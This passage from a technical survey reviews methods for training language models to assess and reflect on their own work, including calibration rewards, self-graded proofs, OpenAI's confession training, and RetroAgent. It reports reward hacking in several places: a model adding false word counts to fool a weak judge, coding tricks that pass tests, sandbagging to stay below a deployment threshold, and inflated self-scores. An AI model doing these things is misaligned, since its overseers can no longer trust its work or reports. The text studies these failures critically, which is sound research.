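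The model could also achieve a low calibration error by reporting 62% confidence every time, so a low error does not prove that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A better test is how often a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. This happened 69% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary training, which is chance level, so the model had learned to tell its answers apart moderately well.

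Asking the model with ordinary training to analyse its uncertainty, without rewarding it for judging itself accurately, reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when told to leave out the analysis.

The skill carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On six datasets the model had not trained on, its calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training and the 0.40 before training, but still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. On mathematics, a separate model trained to predict correctness distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the self-reports did, with 78% on the pairwise test against 67%.

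Accurate self-judgement also does not solve the problem of sparse reward. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the formula gives each a reward of −q². These rewards differ, so the model can learn from the group, but it learns only that its confidence should have been lower. Suppose the model gave a confidence of 0.7 to an attempt that nearly succeeded and 0.1 to a hopeless one. Their rewards are −0.49 and −0.01. The update then favours the hopeless attempt, including its reasoning, because a single reward covers the whole output. The 0.25 reward that *FABSVer* gives for an admitted failure has a similar effect.

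### A proof writer that grades its own proofs

All these methods need an answer key for training, but a mathematical proof has no final answer to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built their check from expert judgements instead.

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score.

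A verifier can predict the right score but cite faults that don't exist. Experts therefore rated the verifier's analyses too, and the researchers used those ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the cited faults exist and justify the score. When the researchers added the meta-verifier's rating to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself. The verifier predicted scores as accurately as before.

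The proof writer starts as a copy of the verifier. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They now require the writer to follow each proof with a written assessment and a grade. For correctly formatted output, the reward is

R = 0.76 R_proof + 0.24 R_assessment

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_assessment is 1 minus the distance between the writer's grade and the verifier's score, multiplied by a rating of the written assessment. With a perfect rating, the rewards are:

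| Verifier's score | Writer's own grade | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

An admitted failure earns almost the same reward as in *FABSVer*. The writer earns more if it finds and repairs a fault before submitting the proof, which is the behaviour Shao and colleagues wanted to encourage.

Another model thus checks the writer's grade, and human judgement affects that check only indirectly. As the proofs improved, labelling them by hand became too slow, so in the last two rounds of training the verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further checks confirmed or rejected the faults it reported. A proof got a low label if enough analyses found a confirmed fault, and a 1 if none did. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Repeated analysis helps catch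 faults that the verifier sometimes misses, but if it always misses a proof's faults, the proof is labelled correct and becomes training data.

Experts graded the final test, so its results are much stronger evidence than the verifier's own scores. The trained model wrote 64 proofs for each problem, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its proofs. These results come from the whole system, so they do not show how much the 0.24 of the reward given for accurate self-assessment contributed.

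### Kimi K2: practising on tasks with known answers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI extended self-judgement to creative writing and open-ended questions when it trained Kimi K2, a large model released in July 2025. K2 writes several responses to a request, then compares them in pairs to produce a ranking, which provides the reward.

The critic first learned from collections of preferences between responses. It then trained alongside the writer on K2's latest attempts at tasks where a program can check the result. Having to keep judging checkable work accurately is meant to keep the critic reliable on essays too. *Soft-SVeRL* also uses labelled data.

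There is no answer key for the essays, so the critic's judgments of them are reliable only if its skill transfers from tasks with checkable answers. A critic may learn to spot a failed program without learning what makes a story good. The results in *Beyond Binary Rewards* are a reason for caution, because calibration weakened even between one kind of factual question and another.

Moonshot also gave the critic written criteria, such as clarity and relevance, and rules against known tricks. A response may not open by praising the user or explain why it is good. The second rule blocks the kind of self-praise that won approval in the RLME experiment. But the rules also penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", so they work against the honest expression of doubt that the Brier score encourages. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may overstate its certainty as a result.

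### Confessions: a separate reward for honesty

A model can also report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers a request and then, when asked, writes a "confession". In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, reports whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult decisions.

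A separate judge model scores the confession for honesty. That score affects only the confession's reward, and the answer keeps its own reward even if the confession admits cheating. If admitting it lowered the answer's reward, the model would do better to stay silent. Keeping the rewards separate removes that reason to hide cheating but doesn't discourage the cheating itself. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can collect the reward for turning themselves in and also keep the proceeds.

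The judge has no correct labels to compare the confession with, so it can only assess whether the account is complete and well supported. The model could in principle earn reward with a convincing lie, but Barak and colleagues argue that the truth is usually easier to support. On a programming task, for example, an honest solution might have a 10% chance of passing and a trick a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time, but the model could instead admit it and point to the line of code that contains it. Admitting it earns more reward if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time.

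An experiment with a deliberately weak judge, which was bad at counting, supports this argument. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to add "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whatever their real length, and the judge increasingly accepted the false counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more honest, until the model admitted nearly every failure. Checking one sentence that the model has singled out is much easier than counting the words in every sentence of a letter. The result is weaker evidence about misconduct that remains hard to confirm after the model has admitted it.

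Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model misbehaved, because it would mean hiding nearly half of all violations if the model misbehaved in 10% of cases, but very few of them if it misbehaved in 80%. OpenAI attributes most missed confessions to confusion, where the instructions were unclear or the model had not noticed its mistake, but an honesty reward cannot make a model report an error it does not recognise.

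In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction. Before training, it had often only expressed doubt. On a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, confessions seemed to get worse. The model had been told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit.

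Models can also confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, without any confession training, admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, in response to 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. A trainer who rewards admissions therefore also has to check for false ones.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training, even with separate rewards, changes the same weights that the model uses for its normal work, so it could in theory make that work worse. The paper's method instead trains honest reporting into a small set of additional weights, which stay switched off while the model answers.

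A confession follows a fixed list of instructions and objectives, so it can also miss problems nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues therefore see it as a complement to reading the model's reasoning, which may reveal unexpected problems without anyone asking about them.

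## 2025 to 2026: testing a reflection by what the next attempt achieves

A trainer can also judge a reflection by having the model retry the task with the reflection in its context and using an external check to see whether it succeeds. The reward doesn't depend on a grade from the model, so the model can't increase it just by praising its first attempt. *Reflexion* used reflections for retries in 2023 but didn't train the model to write better ones.

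### Rewarding only the reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, turned the result of the retry into a reward:

1. The model attempts a task and a program checks the answer. If the answer is right, the process stops.
2. After a failure, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
3. It tries the same task again with the explanation in its context.
4. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards the tokens of the explanation. The trainer sets the advantage of all other tokens to zero, even those of the successful answer.

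The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, wanted the model to get better at reflecting in general instead of specialising in one task. They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the model had to pick the right software tool from a list of up to eight and fill in its parameters exactly. The second was Countdown, in a version where the model must use every number once. They trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks that each model had already failed. These are the results for four of the ten combinations of model and task:

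| Model and task | First attempt, untrained | With retry, untrained | First attempt, trained | With retry, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B, tools | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, tools | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |

The paper's headline gains of 18.1 points on tools and 34.7 on Countdown come from comparing the two "with retry" columns for the smallest models. The average gains over all models are 9.0 and 16.0 points.

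Most of the improvement appears on the first attempt, before the model has reflected. On Countdown, the smallest model's first-attempt score rose by 28.9 points. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflecting improves reasoning in general, but their tests of other skills give little support for this. Scores on two standard mathematics tests mostly changed by less than a point, and Qwen2.5 7B lost about two points on each.

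The gains may be more specific to the task. The share of the smallest model's Countdown answers that used the wrong numbers fell from 73.7% before training to 34.3% after. A reflection that restates the rule about numbers would help the retry and earn reward, and the model might then follow the rule from the start. A reflection could also contain a correct equation for the retry to copy, and rewarding it would then amount to rewarding the solution. The researchers show one trained reflection, which is short and general, but they don't report how many reflections contained an answer.

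They also did not compare their method with ordinary GRPO on the answers, or with a retry that had no reflection.

### What a retry achieves without a reflection

A reflection's usefulness is the difference it makes to the chance of success:

usefulness = P(success with the reflection) − P(success on a retry without it)

If a model succeeds on 30% of retries without a reflection and 40% with a good one, about three quarters of the successes after the reflection would have happened without it. Telling the two rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 350 retries with a reflection and 350 without.

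Lucky retries are a smaller problem in training than in measurement. Training sometimes rewards a useless reflection because the next attempt happened to succeed, but if that luck does not depend on what the reflection says, it averages out over many updates, as a judge's random errors do. A researcher who reports only that scores rose after reflection, however, cannot tell how much of the gain came from the reflection and how much from the extra attempt.

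*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) included a suitable control, a retry in which the model was told only that its answer was wrong. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and retried those they had got wrong, either with this notice alone or with one of several kinds of reflection. The notice alone improved every model's score significantly. Some gain was certain, because retrying only wrong answers could not lower a score and knowing that one option is wrong narrows the choice. Detailed explanations and instructions helped more than the notice alone, but the models had seen the correct answer before writing them.

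Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a stricter test on 378 programming tasks. After a failure, a model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions. These are the shares of tasks solved in the end:

| What the retry had in context | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
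| Also the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Also a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt, so retries with test output appear to add 12.2 points. Starting afresh added 18.3 points. Verma attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its failed program tends to write nearly the same one again. Models did so in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Reflection reduced anchoring somewhat, but even at 7 billion parameters its 0.8-point lead was not significant, and it used 2.5 times as many tokens.

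These are small models, and reflection can work better when a stronger model has something specific to reflect on. In *DecompGym* (2026), which tests models on designing optimisation algorithms, 66% of retries with reflection succeeded, against 39% of plain ones. With reflection, models solved 963 of 972 combinations of model and problem within three attempts, and 970 within ten. Plain retries took ten attempts to reach 963, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. It helped most when the feedback named the defect. GPT-6 Luna's feedback mostly said only that it had missed a target, and in its first three attempts it solved 75 problems with reflection and 76 without.

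Comparing a retry only with the first attempt can therefore mislead. *R³L* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's retry after reflection beat its first attempt 73.9% of the time on the household tasks of ALFWorld and 36.5% of the time on WebShop. But WebShop scores are graded, so a second run without reflection could beat the first up to half the time, since neither run has an advantage. Without a plain retry for comparison, the WebShop figure is little evidence that reflection helped.

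### Learning to act without the reflection

Once a model is in use, it often gets only one attempt and no feedback. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train the model to do on its first attempt what it could previously do only after reflecting. The method, ERL for short, works as follows:

1. The model attempts task x and receives a reward and feedback in words.
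2. If the reward is below the maximum, it writes a reflection Δ. It can draw on a memory of an earlier reflection that led to success.
3. It makes a second attempt y₂ with the task and the reflection in context, but without the record of the first attempt.
4. GRPO updates the model on both attempts and the reflection. The reflection's reward is the reward of the second attempt.
5. If the second attempt earned any reward, the trainer removes the reflection from the context and trains the model to produce the same attempt from the task alone.

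The last step minimises

−log π(y₂ | x)

over the second attempts that earned reward. The model wrote y₂ with Δ in view, but Δ is missing from this formula, so the model has to learn the improved behaviour itself.

Two of the test environments are small grid games with hidden rules. In FrozenLake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it must push a box onto a target. Letters stand for the objects, nobody tells the model what they mean, and it gets 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The third task is HotpotQA with a search tool. The researchers compared ERL with ordinary GRPO, which got ten attempts per task, and gave ERL roughly half as many first attempts and as many second ones. Extra attempts therefore cannot explain the differences. The final tests used no reflection, and for the games they used 100 new grids each:

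| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo 3 7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Olmo 3 7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

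The advertised gains of "up to 81%" on Sokoban and "up to 11%" on HotpotQA are percentage points, and both come from Qwen3. Olmo gained 16 points on Sokoban and 3 on HotpotQA.

The last column shows that Qwen3 got 53 of its 81 points on Sokoban without writing a reflection. In that version, the second attempt had the full record of the first in context, plus a general instruction to do better. The written reflection accounts for at most the other 28 points, because the version with a reflection also removes the failed attempt from the model's context. Verma's results suggest that seeing the failed attempt may itself be a handicap. The FrozenLake results are mixed, since the version without reflection did much worse than ordinary GRPO with Qwen3 but better with Olmo. Shi and colleagues did not run a version whose second attempt had only the task in context, which would settle the question.

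The games also suit this kind of reflection unusually well. The model is prompted to write a rulebook covering what the symbols mean, what each action does and which strategies work. Since the hidden rules are the same on every grid, one correct rulebook helps on all of them. On HotpotQA there was less to discover, and the gains were smaller.

### When the reflection gives away the answer

A reflection can raise the next attempt's chance of success simply by containing the solution. For Sokoban, it could list the winning moves. Averaging over many attempts reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove this problem, because reflections that contain the answer keep earning reward.

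Shi and colleagues at first had the model reflect after successes as well as failures, and it sometimes wrote shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current task but didn't help on any other. They now ask for reflections only after failures. This stops the model from copying a solution it has just produced into its reflection, but after a failure it can still work out the right moves and write them down.

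The final tests are less vulnerable to the leak, since a list of moves for an old grid doesn't help on a new one. Even a leaked solution can be good training material in ERL, because the model learns to produce a correct attempt from the task alone, so the improvement in the policy is real wherever the correct attempts came from. But when a solution leaks, the reflection's reward no longer measures how good the lesson is.

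To keep reflections from leaking the answer, Renze and Guven replaced the answer options with "[REDACTED]" wherever they appeared in a reflection. They also did a separate run without redaction to measure how much the answer itself would have helped. The redacted versions scored lower, so redaction did block direct leaks. But as the researchers acknowledge, a step-by-step solution still points to the answer even when its last line is redacted.

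A third approach judges a reflection by how well it works across a batch of tasks. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the model reads a batch of attempts and writes new general instructions, and the reward is an agent's average score when it repeats the batch with those instructions. In a batch of ten, revealing the answer to one task can raise the average by at most 0.1, while a rule that helps on every task can raise it much more. Averaging also reduces the effect of luck. The instructions could still contain hints for several tasks in the batch, so new tasks remain a better test.

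### Training on explanations alone

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, dropped both the retry and the reward. Their method, ROFT, has a model attempt a software repair and then write four short explanations of the attempt. Each should name an important decision, give the evidence for or against it, correct it if necessary and say when the lesson applies. The trainer then fine-tunes the model to reproduce these explanations:

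loss = −(1/T) Σ log π(yⱼ | h, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here h is the record of the attempt, yⱼ is a token of an explanation, and T is the number of explanation tokens in the batch. The model uses the actions in h only as context and does not train to repeat them. Successes and failures count equally, and nobody checks the quality of the explanations. The model is tested later on new tasks, with no explanation in its context.

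The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 repair tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2% |
| ERL, adapted to this task | 45.6% |
| Explanations written by a stronger model | 46.0% |
| The model's successful revisions of its own work | 46.8% |
| The model's own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0% |
| GRPO, 40 updates | 48.0% |
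| ROFT, 20 updates | 49.2% |

ROFT's lead over GRPO is six problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the paper's abstract lists ROFT's solve rate as 26.8%, but the count in the text, 212 of 731 problems, works out to 29.0%. GRPO solved 25.3%. ROFT's advantage in training time is clearer, since 40 updates took 4.3 hours with ROFT and 8.3 hours with GRPO.

In one control, the model wrote its explanations without learning whether its attempt had passed the final tests. It again solved 49.2%. Light and colleagues suggest that the model learned enough from the results of tests the agent ran while working. However, the researchers had already used test verdicts to choose the 767 tasks on which the untrained model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

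It is not obvious why this should work at all. If a model trains on random samples of its own text, the average gradient is zero:

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The samples push the model in different directions and cancel out. ROFT avoids this partly by drawing explanations at a temperature of 0.9, which favors likely words more than the model's own probabilities do, and by discarding those that are too long. Training then makes the model more confident in what it already tends to write, and the explanations did become less varied. Part of the gain could come from this sharpening instead of from the lessons. Training on unselected attempts, without explanations, also gained 2.8 points. A run with explanations shuffled between attempts would help separate the two effects, but the paper reports none.

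When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for explanations of how to solve the task faster, later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens, although training did not penalise length. This is the best evidence that the content of the explanations matters.

Light and colleagues also trained on single tasks that the untrained model had failed 64 times out of 64. GRPO has nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. After 40 updates, ROFT solved one such task 1.75% of the time and another 3.29%. The untrained model could already have had success rates this low, since a model with a true rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. The result is more convincing for a task that the untrained model had solved twice in 64 attempts, because the success rate rose from about 3% to 12%.

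### Explaining why an expert chose differently

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026; first posted October 2025) also train a model on explanations without an external reward, but they need expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the model tries a few other actions and observes the results. It then explains why the expert's action was better, and is trained on the explanation followed by that action. In their WebShop example, the expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15 and the model tries a red one for $30. The model then explains that the red shirt exceeds the $20 budget.

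This beat plain imitation of the expert in all 24 combinations of task and model, by 0.6 to 15 points. The explanations helped only if the model had seen the results of the other actions. With Llama 3.1 8B on WebShop, imitation reached 47.3% and the full method 58.2%, but the score fell to 25.0% when the model wrote its explanations without seeing those results.

### A useful reflection need not be true

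Suppose the agent finds the right sneakers but forgets to select the colour, then writes: "My search was too vague. Next time, use more keywords and check every option before buying." On the retry, it checks the options, selects the colour and succeeds. The advice was useful, but the diagnosis was false because the first search had found the right product. GRPO makes the whole reflection more likely, including the false diagnosis. An agent that correctly blames the missing colour may still run out of steps on the retry, and GRPO then makes its accurate diagnosis less likely.

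With enough retries and a fair comparison, the outcomes show how a reflection changes this model's chances on this kind of task. "I failed because my search was too vague" implies that the first attempt would have succeeded with a better search. To test that, a researcher would have to return to the first attempt, change only the search and let the agent continue, which none of these experiments did. Light and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable test verdict does not validate an explanation's claims about causes.

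Zhang and colleagues' method can require a false explanation. The prompt asks why the expert's action was better than the alternatives, but when the model tried many alternatives, some would also have led to success, so the model had to find fault with a good action.

A false diagnosis may be harmless on the task that produced it but mislead the model on the next one. Shi and colleagues suspect this happened with Olmo on Sokoban, the one case where ERL did better without its memory. A weak model's early mistakes may have stayed in the stored reflections and shaped later ones. The risk matters for methods such as *RetroAgent*, which store lessons to reuse on other tasks.

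## March 2026: scores and lessons written after each episode

RetroAgent, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, has the model reflect after each episode, scoring its progress and writing a lesson. The score becomes part of the model's reward, and the lesson goes into the prompt for similar tasks later.

### What the model writes

On WebShop, the prompt lists four subtasks: searching for the product, applying filters, selecting an item and completing the purchase. The model marks each as completed or incomplete, and its progress score is the share marked completed, so three out of four gives 0.75. The model also states whether the attempt succeeded and writes one lesson about its actions and one about how it moved around the shop.

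The checklist for puzzles is generous. In Sokoban, played with two boxes on a 6 × 6 grid, the model gets credit for making two valid moves, reaching a box, pushing one, avoiding dead ends, getting a box onto a target and moving with some visible plan. The prompt instructs it to give credit for "ANY positive demonstration, even in failed games". A program could check most of this list from the positions on the board, and only the last item needs a judge.

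### From a score to a reward

Let φ be the model's score for an attempt. The self-written reward is

R_self = max(0, φ − b)

where b is a baseline for that particular task. It equals the highest average success rate that any earlier group of attempts at the task reached. It starts at zero and never falls. The environment determines success, so the model can't lower the baseline by what it writes. If half of an earlier group succeeded, b is 0.5, and a failed attempt that got halfway now earns nothing.

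The total reward is R_ext + R_self. The environment gives 10 for a success and 0 for a failure, while R_self is at most 1, so a self-written score cannot raise a failure above a success of similar length. When every attempt fails, however, these small scores regain their full influence under GRPO.

Suppose four attempts at the sneaker request from the first section all fail, and b is 0.25. Attempts A and B got no further than the search. C also selected the right sneakers. D set the filters too, but ran out of steps before buying.

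| Attempt | Accurate score | R_self | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | −0.90 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | −0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.30 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.50 | +1.51 |

Training now favours D, as it should.

The next table repeats the calculation with three kinds of inflation:

| Attempt | All scores 0.25 too high, equal lengths | All scores 0.25 too high, B three times as long | Only A inflated, to 1.00 |
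|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.90 | −1.51 | +1.34 |
| B | −0.90 | +0.39 | −1.34 |
| C | +0.30 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| D | +1.51 | +1.25 | +0.45 |

In the first column of advantages, the inflation cancels because it raises every reward and the group average by 0.25. The cancellation is exact only while all the scores stay between the baseline b and 1. A score below b produces no reward until it rises past b, and a score of 1 can't go any higher.

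The middle column differs because of how RetroAgent adds up rewards. It credits the full reward R at each of the episode's T steps and discounts later steps by γ = 0.95:

G = R(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = R(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

An episode of 5 steps multiplies the reward by 4.5, and one of 15 steps by 10.7. A longer episode collects the same reward more times, whereas discounting normally favours quick success. Attempt B did nothing useful in its 15 steps, so an accurate score is zero and its length makes no difference. But if the model overrates every attempt by the same amount, B gets the largest bonus and training starts to favour it.

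Selective inflation, in the last column, does the most harm. The model has marked all four subtasks complete for A, which only searched, so training reinforces A's behaviour more than D's.

RetroAgent removes one incentive for the model to inflate its scores. Training applies R_self only to the text the model wrote during the episode, before the reflection, so it does not directly reinforce writing a higher score, whereas it did in Africa and Ting's experiment. The policy could still learn to act, or to describe its actions, in ways that lead the model to score itself too generously in the reflection.

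The baseline may rarely affect the reward on WebShop, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a safeguard that ties the reward to demonstrated performance. Training takes 150 updates with a batch size of 16, so it makes at most 2,400 draws from WebShop's 12,087 requests. If the draws are random, about nine in ten are requests that have not been drawn before, for which b is still zero.

The paper also proves that the added reward steers training towards "valuable" attempts. It calls an attempt valuable if the model's own score exceeds the baseline by some margin, so the proofs hold whether or not the scores are accurate.

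### How the program picks a lesson

Each entry in the memory holds a task, the lesson, the trajectory it came from, the outcome, a usefulness value u and a count n of how often the program has retrieved it. For a new task, the program rates the entries on three things:

1. **Relevance.** A small, fixed language model turns each task description into a list of numbers, and the program measures how similar the lists are. It discards entries with a similarity below 0.4.
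2. **Usefulness.** The value u starts at 0.5. After an episode that used the lesson, it becomes 0.95u + 0.05û, where û is that episode's success score between 0 and 1. One success raises u to 0.525 and one failure lowers it to 0.475.
3. **Exploration.** The program adds a bonus of √(ln N / n), where N is the number of retrievals across the whole memory. The bonus is large for lessons it has hardly tried and shrinks with use.

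With the default settings, these combine into

S = 0.7 × relevance + 0.3 × (u + √(ln N / n))

and the lesson with the highest S goes into the prompt. Take N = 1,000 and a proven lesson with relevance 0.9, usefulness 0.7 and 20 retrievals. It gets S = 1.02. A newer lesson with relevance 0.6, usefulness 0.5 and a single retrieval gets 1.36, so the program tries it. If its usefulness is still 0.5 after five retrievals, its S has dropped to 0.92 and the proven lesson wins again.

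Usefulness has little effect on which lessons the program retrieves. Under the full formula, the program retrieved most lessons about five times. Five successes in a row raise u to 0.61 and five failures lower it to 0.39, a gap that changes S by 0.07. The difference in bonus between one retrieval and five changes S by 0.44, so the program mostly rotates among relevant lessons.

The WebShop results fit this reading. GRPO with the discounted sum above and no lessons succeeded on 74.7% of requests. Adding lessons chosen by relevance alone gave 70.1%, and choosing them by both relevance and usefulness gave 69.5%. Adding the exploration bonus to the second method raised the success rate to 78.6%. Without the bonus, the program kept retrieving the same small set of lessons, many of them more than 15 times. The two lower success rates varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 5.5 and 8.7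 points), so it isn't certain that badly chosen lessons do harm, but there is no sign that the usefulness value helps.

Zhang and colleagues also got better results when they lowered the weight on relevance from 0.7 to 0.3, which they take as evidence that usefulness is important. But the change also raises the weight on exploration by the same amount.

One problem is that u records how often success followed a lesson, not how much the lesson improved the odds, so a lesson that comes up mainly on easy requests will get a high u. RetroAgent already collects the data for a fairer measure, because four of the eight attempts in each group have a lesson in the prompt and four do not. But it uses this split only to keep some attempts independent of the memory, and doesn't compare the two halves. Giving lessons to half the group did slightly better than giving them to all eight attempts (75.3% against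 72.9%), though the first figure has a standard deviation of 4.3.

The paper's own example shows how hard it is to attribute an improvement to a lesson. The agent has to buy an officially licensed pink T-shirt, which it fails to do at step 65 of training and manages at step 150. At step 150, its prompt includes a lesson that earlier search terms had not matched the available products, but it types exactly the same search as at step 65. Both times it opens the first product on the results page, which is the wrong shirt at step 65 and the right one at step 150. The later agent also chooses the correct colour, fit and size, whereas the earlier one noticed that its shirt didn't match and bought it anyway. The policy may well have improved, but there is no evidence in the record that this lesson was the reason.

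### Told the outcome, or trained to predict it

The reflection comes in two variants. In the in-context variant, the prompt states whether the attempt succeeded and includes an earlier trajectory with the opposite outcome, so after a failure, for example, the model can compare its attempt with a success. Zhang and colleagues call this pairwise induction. The model is never trained to write these reflections.

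In the trained variant, the model sees only its own trajectory and has to work out the outcome for itself. A separate reward trains the reflection:

R_reflect = R_ext × [1 if the prediction matches the outcome, otherwise 0]

According to the paper's appendix, R_ext is 10 for a success and 0 for a failure. That gives:

| Outcome | Prediction | R_reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 10 |
| Success | Failure | 0 |
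| Failure | Failure | 0 |
| Failure | Success | 0 |

If an attempt has probability p of having succeeded, predicting success earns 10p on average, while predicting failure earns 0 even when correct. The best strategy is therefore to predict success however bad the attempt was, so this is not a proper scoring rule.

The update widens the problem because it multiplies the log-probability of the whole reflection by R_reflect without subtracting a group average. Reflections with a reward of 0 therefore do not change the weights, and the model learns only from reflections that correctly report a success. Those presumably mark most subtasks as completed, so training on them could also raise the progress scores the model gives to failed episodes.

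The formula may misdescribe the method. Zhang and colleagues write that they multiply by R_ext to bring the two rewards to the same size, and the appendix lists R_reflect as either 0 or 10. If the training code gives a reward of 10 for every correct prediction, predicting failure has an expected reward of 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The model then does best by predicting the more likely outcome, which is a very different incentive from the one the formula implies.

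The published accuracy curves don't show whether the model can recognise a failure. In the trained variant, prediction accuracy dipped slightly before step 75 of training and then rose steadily. But a model that always predicts success would also become more accurate as the policy improved, and would end up right about 80% of the time on WebShop. Separate accuracy figures for successes and failures would distinguish between these two explanations.

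In the in-context variant, accuracy declined steadily as the policy improved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflection has to be trained alongside the policy to keep up with it. They may be right, but the result is strange because the prompt in this variant states the outcome and the model only has to repeat it. The decline may be due more to careless reading than to poor judgement.

They also trained a version that was given a second trajectory but not the outcome. Its predictions were the most accurate, but it succeeded on only 77.1% of WebShop requests, against 82.3% for the version without the second trajectory. The researchers suspect that comparing two trajectories lets the model infer the outcome without learning to evaluate a single trajectory. If the second trajectory always had the opposite outcome, as in the in-context variant, recognising one as a success would reveal that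 the other failed.

### Results on four tasks

The table gives success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs. GiGPO refines GRPO by also comparing different actions taken from the same situation across attempts, and it uses no self-judgement. In Minesweeper, the model uses numbered clues to find hidden mines, here three on a 6 × 6 board.

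| Task | GRPO | GiGPO | RetroAgent, in-context | RetroAgent, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.3 ± 4.3% | 90.8 ± 1.3% | 91.7 ± 1.2% | 95.6 ± 2.3% |
| WebShop | 66.9 ± 1.2% | 72.8 ± 3.2% | 78.9 ± 3.6% | 82.3 ± 1.6% |
| Sokoban | 11.2 ± 2.5% | 21.9 ± 2.8% | 32.6 ± 4.6% | 38.3 ± 3.4% |
| Minesweeper | 39.3 ± 2.7% | 41.1 ± 1.2% | 47.9 ± 2.0% | 48.2 ± 2.0% |

The trained variant beats GRPO by 18.3, 15.4, 27.1 and 8.9 points. Its lead over GiGPO is much smaller on ALFWorld but still 16 points on Sokoban.

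With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the results are less consistent. The trained variant scored higher than GiGPO on WebShop (80.5% against 77.7%) and Minesweeper (59.9% against 48.2%). On Sokoban, it scored 24.5%, below the in-context variant's 39.1%. The in-context variant scored 71.9% on WebShop, below GiGPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training the reflection can interfere with training the actions.

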